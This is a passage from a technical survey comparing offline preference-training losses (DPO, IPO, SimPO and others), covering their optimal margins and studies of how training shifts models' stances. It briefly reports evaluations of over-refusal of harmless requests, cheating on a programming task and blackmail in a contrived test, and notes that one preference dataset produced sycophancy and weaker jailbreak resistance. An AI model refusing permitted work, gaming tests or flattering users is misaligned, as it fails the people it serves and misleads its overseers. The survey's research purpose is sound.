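Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compare the methods through one general objective, ΨPO, which has a replaceable part. Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a random annotator prefers answer y to answer y′, and let μ be the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset. The ΨPO policy maximises

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with y drawn from the policy π and y′ from μ. The function Ψ can take any form as long as it never decreases. The second term is the familiar penalty from RLHF, so methods in this framework differ only in how Ψ turns a chance of winning into a reward.

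IPO is named after the identity function it uses, Ψ(q) = q, which makes an answer's reward its average chance of beating an answer from the dataset. DPO corresponds to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log[q/(1 − q)], if preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model.

DPO's logit magnifies differences in win rate near certainty. Raising an answer's win rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to its score, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 and going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. Under IPO, the same three steps add 0.10, 0.01 and 0.009. DPO's objective therefore puts far more weight than IPO's on small differences between near-certain winners, which is the core of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' criticism of it.

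### Unanimous preferences

If every annotator prefers y to y′, the log-odds are infinite and no finite penalty weight β can offset them, so DPO's best policy never produces y′. IPO's reward cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always affects its best policy. With two answers and a uniform reference policy, IPO's best policy gives y a probability of 62% when β = 1 and 99.3% when β = 0.1, while DPO's gives it 100% in both cases.

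Preference datasets make annotators look unanimous far more often than they are. If 80% of annotators would prefer an answer, three independent labels all favour it about half the time, and a single label always looks unanimous. Most public datasets have one rater per pair or release only the aggregated verdict, according to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. The DPO loss on such a pair, taken alone, has no finite minimum.

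Ordinary RLHF has the same problem with infinite rewards but tends to avoid it because developers regularise the reward model. This keeps the reward scores finite and the policy trained on them closer to the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that DPO loses this accidental protection because it removes the reward model. They mention early stopping as a partial substitute.

They demonstrated the problem on three answers, A, B and C, with one label per pair: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved nearly all the probability to A at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference as β increased. Tang and colleagues used the same example to compare their six losses and traced the difference to the shape of each loss curve at large margins. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep sloping downwards, so the margin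 of an answer that wins every comparison keeps growing. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses go flat and the squared loss turns back up, so IPO is not the only loss that prevents margins from growing without limit.

The margin grows slowly under DPO, though. At β = 0.1, once the loss on a pair is small, each further tenfold reduction in the loss adds about 23 to the margin. IPO's ceiling also doesn't keep the whole policy near the reference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO limits the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not how far either probability drifts.

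### The best margin for two answers

Most disagreements fall short of unanimity, and for these the three pairwise losses have exact targets. Suppose a prompt has two answers and a share p of the labels favours the first. Let h be the first answer's margin over the second. A label for the first answer contributes f(βh) to the loss and a label for the second contributes f(−βh), so the average is

p · f(βh) + (1 − p) · f(−βh).

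For DPO, the slope of this average with respect to h is β[σ(βh) − p]. It is zero when σ(βh) = p, which gives

h = logit(p)/β.

For IPO, write c for the target 1/(2β). The average loss is p(h − c)² + (1 − p)(h + c)², and its slope is 2[h − (2p − 1)c]. The minimum is therefore at

h = (2p − 1)/(2β).

For the hinge, both terms are active while h lies between −1/β and 1/β, and they add up to 1 − (2p − 1)βh. This falls steadily as h rises, provided p is above one half. Beyond 1/β the first term is zero and the second keeps rising. The minimum is at

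h = 1/β

for every p between one half and 1. At p = 1 the second term has no weight, so the loss is flat from 1/β onwards.

The table gives the resulting margins. Its last two columns show IPO and the hinge with β reset so that their margins are close to DPO's at p = 0.6.

| Share favouring the first answer | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | Hinge, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.025 | Hinge, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
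| 51% | 0.40 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 60% | 4.05 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 21.97 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| 99% | 45.95 | 4.9 | 10 | 19.6 | 4 |
| 100% | infinite | 5 | any value from 10 up | 20 | any value from 4 up |

Margins are logarithms, so small gaps in the table correspond to large differences in odds. At β = 0.1, a 60% majority multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by 58 under DPO, 2.7 under IPO and 22,000 under the hinge. A 90% majority multiplies them by 3.5 billion under DPO, 55 under IPO and still 22,000 under the hinge.

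The three losses in effect estimate different quantities. A converged DPO margin h gives the share of annotators who preferred a given answer, p = σ(βh), and a converged IPO margin gives the same share as p = ½ + βh. A converged hinge margin shows only which answer the majority preferred.

All three still have the same sign, as Bayes consistency requires. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how often a policy raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, compared with the reference policy. This measure depends only on the sign. DPO, IPO and the hinge loss all maximize it in the two-answer case, so if they are judged by how the implicit reward ranks the answers, the table shows only differences of degree.

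### What retuning β can and cannot remove

In each formula β appears only in the denominator, so halving it doubles every margin, and a developer can adjust β to remove any difference in overall scale. This can bring DPO and IPO especially close on contested prompts, because logit(p) is nearly 2(2p − 1) when p is near one half. If IPO uses a quarter of DPO's β, their best margins on these prompts are almost the same. At p = 0.6, they are 4 for IPO and 4.05 for DPO. The margins diverge as agreement grows, since IPO's cannot exceed 20 and DPO's has no upper limit.

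Changing β cannot change the ratio between the best margins at different levels of agreement. At every β, the best margin at 90% agreement is 5.4 times the one at 60% under DPO and 4 times under IPO, while under the hinge loss the two are equal.

If annotators split 55 to 45 on a contested political question and 95 to 5 on whether an assistant should be polite, DPO's best margin is about 15 times as large for politeness as for the political stance, and IPO's is 9 times as large. With the hinge loss, any β strong enough to instil politeness instils the narrow majority's political stance just as strongly. The losses still differ in degree on each prompt, but this difference changes which of the annotators' opinions dominate the trained model.

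Some of this pattern appears in trained language models. For any p below 1, the truncated quadratic loss has the same best margin as the squared loss, and in Tang and colleagues' form of IPO that margin is never more than half of DPO's at the same β. In their summarisation experiments, as predicted, the squared and truncated quadratic losses kept the policy closest to the reference when β was large. The policy moved further under the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, with the hinge in between. When β was small, the losses were hard to tell apart. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the weak link between the offline penalty and KL divergence when regularisation is light. Another possible reason is that a small β puts every target too far away for training to reach in 20,000 steps with any of the losses.

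### SimPO's optimum without a reference policy

SimPO's best solution differs in kind, because it fixes a gap in the model's own probabilities and not a change from where the model began. Let d be the first answer's average log-probability per token minus the second's. With a share p of labels favouring the first answer, the loss is lowest when

p · σ(γ − βd) = (1 − p) · σ(γ + βd).

If γ = 0, this reduces to d = logit(p)/β, the DPO formula with d in place of h. The formula no longer includes the starting model, so SimPO's optimum on the trained pair is the same whether the SFT model favoured the first answer or gave it almost no chance. Under DPO, by contrast, a strong lean in the reference policy carries over to the optimum, and the preference data only add to it or subtract from it.

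SimPO's lack of a reference policy matters more for answers that no annotator has compared. Under DPO's ideal policy, gibberish stays improbable because the reference policy already made it improbable. With γ = 0 and Bradley–Terry preferences, SimPO's ideal policy depends only on each answer's reward and length, so the comparisons would have to supply everything that DPO gets from the reference policy, including the information that gibberish is bad.

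Meng and colleagues acknowledge that without regularisation a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss while producing degenerate text. They did not observe this with proper tuning, and the trained policies stayed reasonably close to the reference model on chosen answers. They credit the small learning rate, the varied preference data and the general robustness of language models, none of which is part of the loss. The closeness therefore comes from how they ran the training.

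Raising the target margin γ widens the best gap. At β = 2, raising γ from 0 to 1 increases the gap from 0.20 to 0.37 per token for a 60% majority, and from 1.10 to 1.55 for a 90% majority. Over 50 tokens, the 60% majority's gap of 0.37 makes the first answer about 90 million times as likely as the second. SimPO's loss keeps falling beyond the target, so the target is not a ceiling like IPO's, and a unanimous pair still has an infinite optimum. As γ grows, the loss looks more like a hinge with a rounded corner at γ, and the ratio between the best gaps for wide and narrow majorities moves closer to 1.

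Meng and colleagues found that a moderate γ helps. Setting it to zero lowered the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% for a Mistral model they had fine-tuned, and from 32.1% to 30.9% for an instruction-tuned one. As they raised γ, the model's rankings of held-out pairs kept getting closer to the annotators', but its win rate rose and then fell. Raising γ also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen answers.

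### How close training comes to the optimum

These results describe a limit that real training may never approach. The derivation assumes enough labels to estimate p accurately, data that cover every answer the model might give, a network that can set each margin freely, and training to convergence. Developers often stop training after about one epoch.

The convergence assumption fits experimental results poorly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* gives a formula for the odds that perfect DPO training would produce, which allows a comparison of ideal and actual models. On pairs from AlpacaFarm, a public preference dataset, perfect optimisation would have given the preferred answer the higher probability in 99% of cases (the median over a range of β values). Two public models trained with DPO, Zephyr-7B and Tulu-2-7B, did so in 42%. Some of that gap could be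 a failure to generalise, since the test used held-out pairs.

A second experiment in the same paper, using training pairs, rules out that explanation. The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO for five epochs on HH-RLHF. At the lowest validation loss, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy did not improve substantially until long after the model had begun to overfit. By then the win rate was falling, so a developer who picks checkpoints by win rate will end up with one far from the optimum.

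Typical settings move the optimum further away. At the best β values in Gorbatovski and colleagues' search, 0.003 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO, DPO's optimal margin for a 60% majority is 135, and IPO's ceiling for a unanimous pair is 500. If margins stay well below these values, IPO's ceiling and DPO's lack of one have little influence on the model.

Stopping training early also hides what is unusual about the hinge loss, which gives 60% and 90% majorities the same margin only once both margins have reached 1/β. If each margin could move freely, its initial speed under any of the three losses would be proportional to 2p − 1, because the losses share the same first gradient. The margin of a 90% pair would therefore grow four times as fast as that of a 60% pair under the hinge loss, just as it would under DPO.

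IPO's result depends on the assumption about data. With one label per pair, a network flexible enough to fit each label separately would drive every IPO margin to 5 in favour of the answer marked as preferred. IPO's result, like the hinge's, would then be unaffected by the share of annotators who prefer each answer. The margins follow the curve (2p − 1)/(2β) only to the extent that the network averages over similar prompts with conflicting labels.

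Full coverage is even less realistic. Raheja and Pochhi present a theorem by Song and colleagues under which offline methods such as DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee that they reach the optimal policy. Global coverage requires the data distribution to give more than a negligible probability to every answer that any policy could favor, but a language model can write endless texts that the distribution almost never produces. Where coverage fails, a range of policies share the lowest IPO loss, as in the three-answer example that left one answer unjudged, and the formula for the best margin does not distinguish between them.

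Networks also cannot set every margin freely. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), DPO projects the true reward function onto the set of reward functions that the network can express. This projection is a compromise between prompts, and losses that penalise errors differently can lead to different compromises. Extra capacity would not always help. Wills and colleagues prove that with three or more answers, preferences that violate Bradley–Terry leave an error that no network can remove. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that when preferences do fit Bradley–Terry, IPO's ideal policy keeps the annotators' order whichever answers the developer samples, so it ranks answers in the same order as DPO's ideal policy.

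### When the favoured answer changes

The expenses example shows how different margins can lead to opposite advice. The reference policy favours a private word over reporting the colleague by 6 units of log-probability. If 60% of annotators favour reporting and β = 0.1, the ideal DPO policy still recommends a private word seven times as often as reporting, and the ideal IPO policy about 150 times as often. The ideal hinge policy recommends reporting 55 times as often as a private word. All three favour reporting more than the reference policy does.

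On this prompt alone, changing β can remove the disagreement. DPO also favours reporting when β is below about 0.068, and IPO does when β is below about 0.017. Retuning fails when a second prompt requires β to change in the opposite direction. Suppose every annotator prefers the first answer in a second pair, but the reference policy favours the other by 30 units, a plausible gap between answers several hundred tokens long. DPO at β = 0.1 would eventually reverse this pair while still favouring the private word on the first prompt. IPO can reverse it only if its maximum margin, 1/(2β), exceeds 30. Its margin for a 60% majority is a fifth of that maximum, so it would exceed 6 and reverse the first pair too. Gradient descent on the hinge loss stops both margins at 1/β, so any β that reverses the second pair also reverses the first. Neither IPO nor the hinge loss can therefore match DPO's stances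 on both prompts at any β.

This would be a real difference in direction, but it would appear only after long DPO training. The DPO loss on the second pair would have to fall from 0.693 to below 0.049 before the model favoured the other answer, and DPO runs seldom reverse even the reference policy's milder errors.

SimPO is more likely to aim at a different result. For two answers of equal length, its optimum makes the majority's choice more probable at every β, however narrow the majority. At any fixed β, DPO and IPO leave the minority's answer more probable if the reference policy favoured it strongly enough, except under DPO when annotators are unanimous. The losses should therefore differ most on prompts where a slim majority of annotators rejects an answer that the SFT model strongly favours. Even there, a SimPO run that stops early may leave that answer more probable, and how strongly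 the SFT model favoured it depends on the earlier fine-tuning, not on the preference loss.

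## The view that data and earlier fine-tuning decide the values

The third view is that the texts a developer chooses for SFT and preference training shape a model's values more than the loss does. Studies that ask models for their opinions support this view when the chosen and rejected answers take similar stances. When the answers take opposite stances, DPO can reverse the values a model learned in SFT. In the one study that compared DPO and SimPO on such data, SimPO changed models' values much less, but the study also trained SimPO with a much lower learning rate.

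### Measuring stances during training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured expressed values directly throughout training. They describe a model's value on a topic by the average probabilities that its answers support the topic, stay neutral or oppose it.

Their questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. They used GPT-4o to turn statements into questions, grouped the questions by meaning, and kept 11 topics on which people's values clearly differ, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They drew 50 questions per topic, 550 in all. At each checkpoint the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability of each stance. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned the same label to 93% of a sample of 25,000 answers.

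Two measures summarise the changes. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's probability over a stage of training, so a rise in support from 0.30 to 0.45 is a drift of +0.15. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the stance's probability comes close to its peak or low point.

Small drifts are hard to distinguish from noise with 50 questions per topic. If a stance's probability varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.4, its average has a 95% margin of error of about 0.11. A change measured on the same questions is usually more precise, but a drift of 0.05 could still be noise. The three stances are also crude. Bhatia and colleagues note that an answer opposing immigration on economic grounds counts the same as one opposing it on cultural grounds.

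### What supervised fine-tuning puts in place

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on one of two datasets, neither of which was designed to teach opinions. WildChat contains real conversations between users and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains task instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model.

Training on WildChat and training on Alpaca both changed the models' stances early. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's neutral share by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Given the spacing of the checkpoints, that time corresponds to the first checkpoint after training began. Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged (+0.01) and raised support by 0.15. On abortion, support fell by 0.30 with WildChat and rose by 0.15 with Alpaca. The base model and training objective were the same, so the difference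 in direction came from the data alone.

The models trained on WildChat mostly learned not to take sides. When asked whether to stop immigration, a Qwen model replied that an AI has no personal opinions and then set out both positions. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this habit to GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers in WildChat. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 with human feedback, so some of what the models learned from SFT may come from that earlier preference training.

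Evidence from a much larger system also supports this view. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which had gone through SFT and later stages such as reinforcement learning, with versions given only SFT after pretraining. The SFT-only and production models scored similarly on all the tests, which covered ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, cheating on a programming task, and behaviour on 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The researchers had not expected this, and they caution that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

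The Gemini comparison shows that the training stages after SFT together made little difference to these scores, but it doesn't test offline preference losses. The small difference could reflect the data and goals of the later stages as much as their algorithms. Models with similar rates of bad decisions could also make different decisions on individual questions.

A developer may know that SFT instils a trait without knowing which examples are responsible. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, from the same Google DeepMind team, reports that removing examples with an undesirable property often works surprisingly poorly. The traits studied include negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. The claim that "the data decide" is therefore too strong if it means that a developer can remove a value by deleting the examples that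 display it.

### Preference training on standard datasets

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on about 61,000 preference pairs from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. They compared DPO and SimPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples new answers during training and scores them with a reward model. PPO is not an offline preference loss, but it is a useful comparison. They conclude that this preference training causes little or no value drift.

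For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the changes from SFT on WildChat and from the later training on UltraFeedback were as follows.

| Topic | Stance | SFT | Then PPO | Then DPO | Then SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | support | −0.30 | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| | neutral | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| | oppose | −0.43 | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | support | −0.12 | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
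| | neutral | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| | oppose | −0.26 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Climate change | support | −0.03 | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| | neutral | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| | oppose | −0.21 | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

"Little or no drift" fairly describes the results on abortion, where SFT raised neutrality by 0.73 and no later method reduced it by more than 0.13. It does not describe the results on climate change, where SimPO removed almost all of the neutrality that SFT had added and support for climate action ended 0.24 above the base model's level. PPO's effect was nearly as large.

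All three methods made the model take sides more often. Under SimPO and PPO, nearly all the lost neutral answers on immigration and climate change became supportive, while under DPO most became opposed. The preference pairs were the same, so the two offline losses, SimPO and DPO, seem to have shifted the model's answers in different directions on data that developers use.

The comparison is only suggestive, though, because DPO's gains for opposition are about 0.10, close to the margin of error, and it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Bhatia and colleagues also cut each answer off at 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words, which may have affected the labels. A balanced answer that began with the case in favour could lose its second half and look supportive. If the losses taught the model to write answers of different lengths, the cutoff would affect some losses'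 results more than others.

### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small drifts to a small value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets take similar stances. They found that the two answers in a pair often differed in style or tone rather than in their position on the topic.

The explanation fits the way pairwise losses work. DPO pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected one's down with equal weight. If both answers defend immigration, the push towards defending it largely cancels, and the model mostly learns whatever sets the answers apart, such as a friendlier tone. Pairs that favour support can also cancel against pairs that favour opposition. ORPO is an exception, because its imitation term reinforces the chosen answer's stance even when the rejected answer shares it. Bhatia and colleagues did not test ORPO, so their results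 on low-gap data do not cover it.

Preference data can shift a model's stances indirectly even when the value gap is small. If annotators prefer direct, detailed answers regardless of the position taken, a model trained on their choices may stop saying that it has no opinion and take a side instead. The side it takes would depend on pretraining and on how the loss redistributes probability, neither of which the value gap measures. Such a preference for directness could explain why all three methods reduced neutrality on UltraFeedback.

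Audits of preference data can reveal such effects before training. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) builds a taxonomy of human values from earlier work in philosophy and in the social study of science and technology. The researchers used it to classify 6,501 preferences by hand and compared the values in HH-RLHF, WebGPT Comparisons and Alpaca GPT-4-LLM. Such an audit shows which values a dataset contains, but for pairwise training it matters more which values appear more often in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli, Min and Pierson, 2026) addresses the related task of learning readable descriptions of preference data.

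Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, measured that contrast directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to test which features distinguished chosen from rejected answers in Dolci, a public preference dataset made for the Olmo 3 models. Training on Dolci produced sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, and weaker safeguards, among other behaviours. After preference training, the model was worse at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training, than it was after SFT.

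Preference training on a standard dataset can change values a good deal. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through every stage of its training. The researchers gave the model 43,960 queries, each an implicit choice between two of 265 values, and ranked the values by how often its answers favoured them. The ranking changed most during the second SFT stage and DPO, and least during the final stage of reinforcement learning, which used only tasks with checkable answers. Values associated with safety rose in SFT and fell again in DPO.

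The results for Olmo and for Bhatia and colleagues' models need not conflict, because the tests measure different things. In the Olmo test, the answer that most favours a safety value is often a refusal, so a model that becomes more willing to comply with requests will show less support for many such values at once. When the researchers rewrote the test to avoid refusals, the changes still partly followed the same pattern. A dataset may have almost no value gap on immigration but a large one on whether to help with a risky request. Stances on 11 topics are therefore not enough to show that standard preference data do not change values.

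### Training on opposed stances

To find out whether the data or the algorithms limited the drift, Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs with a large value gap. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF on the 11 topics and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write one answer supporting a given value and one opposing it. They made two versions of the dataset, one in which the supporting answer was always the chosen one and one with the labels swapped.

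The table below gives the average change in the favoured stance across the 11 topics, calculated from their results for each topic. Both models had first gone through SFT on WildChat.

| Model | Stance the pairs favour | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3, 3B | opposition | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | support | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
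| Qwen 3, 4B | opposition | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |

DPO changed both models' stances a lot, while PPO barely changed them. SimPO raised support moderately but did not raise opposition. When the labels favoured opposition, SimPO weakened support on some topics, but the lost probability went to neutral answers instead. On gender and LGBTQ+ rights, for example, the Qwen model's support fell by 0.23 and its neutrality rose by the same amount.

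The ranking of the losses from "strong" to "weak" depends on the data. On UltraFeedback, SimPO raised the Llama model's support for climate action by 0.27 and DPO raised it by 0.01. On the synthetic pairs favouring support, DPO raised it by 0.44 and SimPO by 0.24.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances already present in the SFT model and only partly shifts the others. In their immigration example, pairs favouring support raised the Llama model's support by 0.53. Pairs favouring opposition had a smaller effect, raising opposition by 0.46 and lowering support by 0.06, according to the appendix. The main text mislabels the 0.46 as a rise in support.

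Across all the topics, their conclusion holds for the Qwen model but not for the Llama model, which DPO moved slightly further towards opposition than towards support. The rises in opposition included 0.90 on abortion, 0.81 on the death penalty and 0.63 on progressive economic policy. Opposition to abortion therefore went from at most a tenth of the model's position to at least nine tenths. On five of the 11 topics, opposition rose by more than one half, so it ended as the dominant stance whatever its starting level. The description of a loss that amplifies existing stances fits SimPO better than DPO.

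The results for "racism" and "family and relationship values" are hard to interpret because it is unclear what GPT-4o should have counted as support. For example, it could count an answer that endorses traditional families as support for the second topic, even though the synthetic data treat that answer as opposition. In the Llama model, pairs that opposed racism raised the measured support for it by 0.18, while pairs that supported racism lowered it by 0.07. Unclear labels are a more likely cause of this result than a real reversal. Leaving out both topics does not change the pattern in the averages.

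### Step size and starting point

Bhatia and colleagues did not match the losses for distance from the reference policy. They took each method's settings from earlier work, using a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for DPO and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for SimPO and PPO. All three methods used Adam, so the learning rate sets the approximate size of each step. DPO's steps were therefore about 20 times as large as those of the other two, over the same three epochs.

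Drift times suggest that SimPO had not finished shifting the model's stances when training ended. With DPO on pairs favouring support, the Llama model came close to its peak support on every topic by 56% of the way through training. With SimPO, it took at least 90% of training to do so on climate change, abortion, immigration, religion and work. Those stances were still moving near the end of the run, even though the learning rate was by then falling towards zero.

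Bhatia and colleagues suspected that SimPO's target margin γ was limiting how much it changed the model's values. But the drifts stayed largely the same when they varied γ, which counts against that explanation and leaves the learning rate as an obvious candidate.

A smaller push in the same direction could also explain why SimPO raised support but not opposition. The same change in log-odds shifts some probabilities more than others. If an SFT model supports a policy in 30% of its answers and opposes it in 2%, a weak round of training could raise support noticeably while barely changing opposition, whereas a strong round could raise both noticeably.

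| Change in log-odds | Support, starting at 30% | Opposition, starting at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 54% | 5% |
| +3 | 90% | 29% |

The weak push adds 24 points to support and 3 to opposition, much like SimPO's results. The strong push adds 60 points to support and 27 to opposition, similar to DPO's effect on the Qwen model. So on the synthetic pairs, the gap between the two losses could come entirely from how strongly each one pushes the model. Settling this would require SimPO runs at several learning rates, with the models compared at equal distances from the reference policy.

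The learning rate does not explain the UltraFeedback results as easily, because SimPO moved the model further than DPO on immigration and climate change despite taking much smaller steps. Something other than step size must have contributed, perhaps SimPO's averaging over tokens or its lack of a reference policy. These results are the better evidence that the two losses can produce different stances from the same preference pairs.

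The log-odds example also offers a simpler reason for DPO's dependence on the SFT model than the one Bhatia and colleagues give: a stance that starts out rare needs a larger change in log-odds to become common. They write that DPO's gradient signal is strongest when the SFT model already gives the preferred answer a high probability, but at the first step DPO weights every pair equally, however likely the chosen answer was.

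They also reverse the usual account of β. They write that a smaller β keeps a DPO model closer to the reference policy, and report that an additional experiment confirms this. In the DPO derivation, a smaller β permits larger departures from that policy. They describe the relationship correctly for PPO in the same paper. A smaller β does shrink DPO's first gradient, which could slow a short run, but Adam removes most of that effect. A developer who relied on the paper's claim and lowered β to protect the stances set by SFT would probably weaken that protection.

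PPO's apparent tendency to change values little depended on the SFT data. When Bhatia and colleagues started from models fine-tuned on Alpaca and trained them on pairs favouring opposition, PPO raised opposition by 0.54 on economic policy and 0.42 on climate change, while DPO raised it by 0.31 and 0.11. The appendix gives identical drift magnitudes for two different Alpaca-trained models, almost certainly a copying error, so it is unclear which model these figures describe. Every PPO run included the KL penalty, so the penalty cannot fully explain why the WildChat-trained models changed little.

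A likely reason is that PPO learns only from answers the model produces. On many topics a WildChat-trained model gives neutral answers nearly every time, so the reward model has few opposing answers to score highly. An Alpaca-trained model gives one-sided answers more often. DPO avoids this limitation because the dataset supplies an opposing answer in every pair. Here the data from the earlier stage determined which algorithm changed the model more, and the ranking reversed on several topics.

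### The same pairs with different results

Experiments on Olmo confirm that the effect of preference data depends on the starting model. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* ran DPO on 16,000 pairs and then on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected labels swapped. The swapped labels, which favoured safer answers, changed the model's values more, even though the value gap was the same size in both runs. SFT had already moved Olmo towards safety, and the swapped pairs reinforced that tendency.

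In another experiment, training Olmo with DPO on HH-Harmless made it less safe, even though annotators for this part of HH-RLHF had chosen the less harmful of two answers. The researchers attribute the drop in safety to the chosen answers, which were safer than the rejected ones but far less safe than what Olmo would have written on its own. An auditor who compared only the two answers in each pair would have predicted that the training would make Olmo safer.

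The choice of loss might also matter here. DPO rewards only the gap between the two answers, whereas ORPO also trains the model to imitate the chosen one, so it seems more likely to pull a safe model towards unsafe text. The Olmo experiments used only DPO for preference training, so they cannot show whether ORPO would do more damage.

Value changes can still be predicted fairly well from the data by using the starting model's internal activity. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, recorded how Olmo's internal activity differed between the chosen and rejected answers, and compared those differences with directions representing particular values. This method required no training and predicted DPO's changes to Olmo's values with a rank correlation of 0.741. The longer study covered more models and datasets, but its researchers call their results somewhat inconclusive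 and suspect that their approximations were too simple. They also caution that a general tendency to refuse or comply could explain much of the method's success. Neither study shows that the loss is irrelevant, which would require the same predictions to hold for models trained on the same pairs with IPO, KTO or SimPO.

Changing the objective can change which traits a model learns from fixed data. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in an SFT dataset to show a trait such as overconfidence or cheerfulness. For 5% of the prompts in a DPO dataset, they generated new pairs in which the chosen answer showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. A Llama model trained on the altered data acquired the trait. They altered the SFT data too because they think preference training can hardly teach a trait that the model almost never shows after SFT without damaging its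 other abilities. One of several remedies they tried, reward shaping, keeps every pair but replaces the reward r with r − λs, where s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait and λ sets the size of the correction. This reduces the reward for expressing the trait, and the model expressed it much less often than after ordinary DPO.

Reward shaping works because someone has specified which trait to discount. DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO have no term that discounts a stance or a trait. SimPO comes closest because it averages over tokens, which corrects for the length of an answer but not for the opinion in it.

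## Failures that most of the losses share

Offline preference losses with different formulas often fail in the same ways. Training can lower the probability of the answers that annotators chose, make a model worse once it has moved too far, and leave most wrong rankings uncorrected. These failures come partly from a structure that the losses share, but they do not show that the losses are interchangeable. The shared structure determines so little of the policy that two models with the same fault can give different answers.

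### An answer that nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 under the reference policy. Annotators compare only A and B, and they prefer A. One trained policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.2, 0.02 and 0.78, and another gives them 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. Both policies make A ten times as likely as B, so both have a margin of log 10, or about 2.3. But the first policy usually answers C, which no annotator judged, while the second almost never does.

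The table shows the loss for each policy if every answer is one token long. It uses β = 0.5 for the losses with a reference policy, β = 2 and γ = 1 for SimPO, λ = 0.1 for ORPO, and λ_D = λ_U = 1 and the exact KL divergence as the baseline for KTO.

| Loss | Policy (0.2, 0.02, 0.78) | Policy (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| IPO | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| SLiC hinge | 0 | 0 |
| SimPO | 0.03 | 0.03 |
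| KTO | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Cal-DPO | 4.99 | 0.15 |
| ORPO | 1.62 | 0.11 |

Any loss that depends only on h gives the two policies the same score, and so does SimPO when the answers are equally long. Cal-DPO strongly favours the second policy because it has a separate target for each answer. KTO favours it only slightly because the second policy is further from the reference, which raises KTO's baseline (0.84 against 0.39) and cancels part of A's gain. The difference in ORPO's scores comes mainly from its imitation term, but its comparison term also differs between the policies. Gorbatovski and colleagues show algebraically that the comparison term contains its own imitation component.

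Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the same freedom exists in real datasets. They write each comparison as a list with one entry for every possible answer, with +1 for the chosen answer, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for the rest. The loss depends on the policy only through the difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers in each comparison. Since there are far fewer comparisons than possible texts, many changes to the policy leave all these differences the same. For a prompt with one pair, halving the probability of both answers and giving the freed probability to any other text would not change the loss.

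In a small experiment, a recurrent network was trained to pick one of three actions at each step of a branching path. It first learned to imitate a preferred path, then trained on a single comparison between two paths. DPO, IPO and the hinge loss all made both compared paths less likely and moved substantial probability to paths outside the comparison.

### Why similar answers lose probability together

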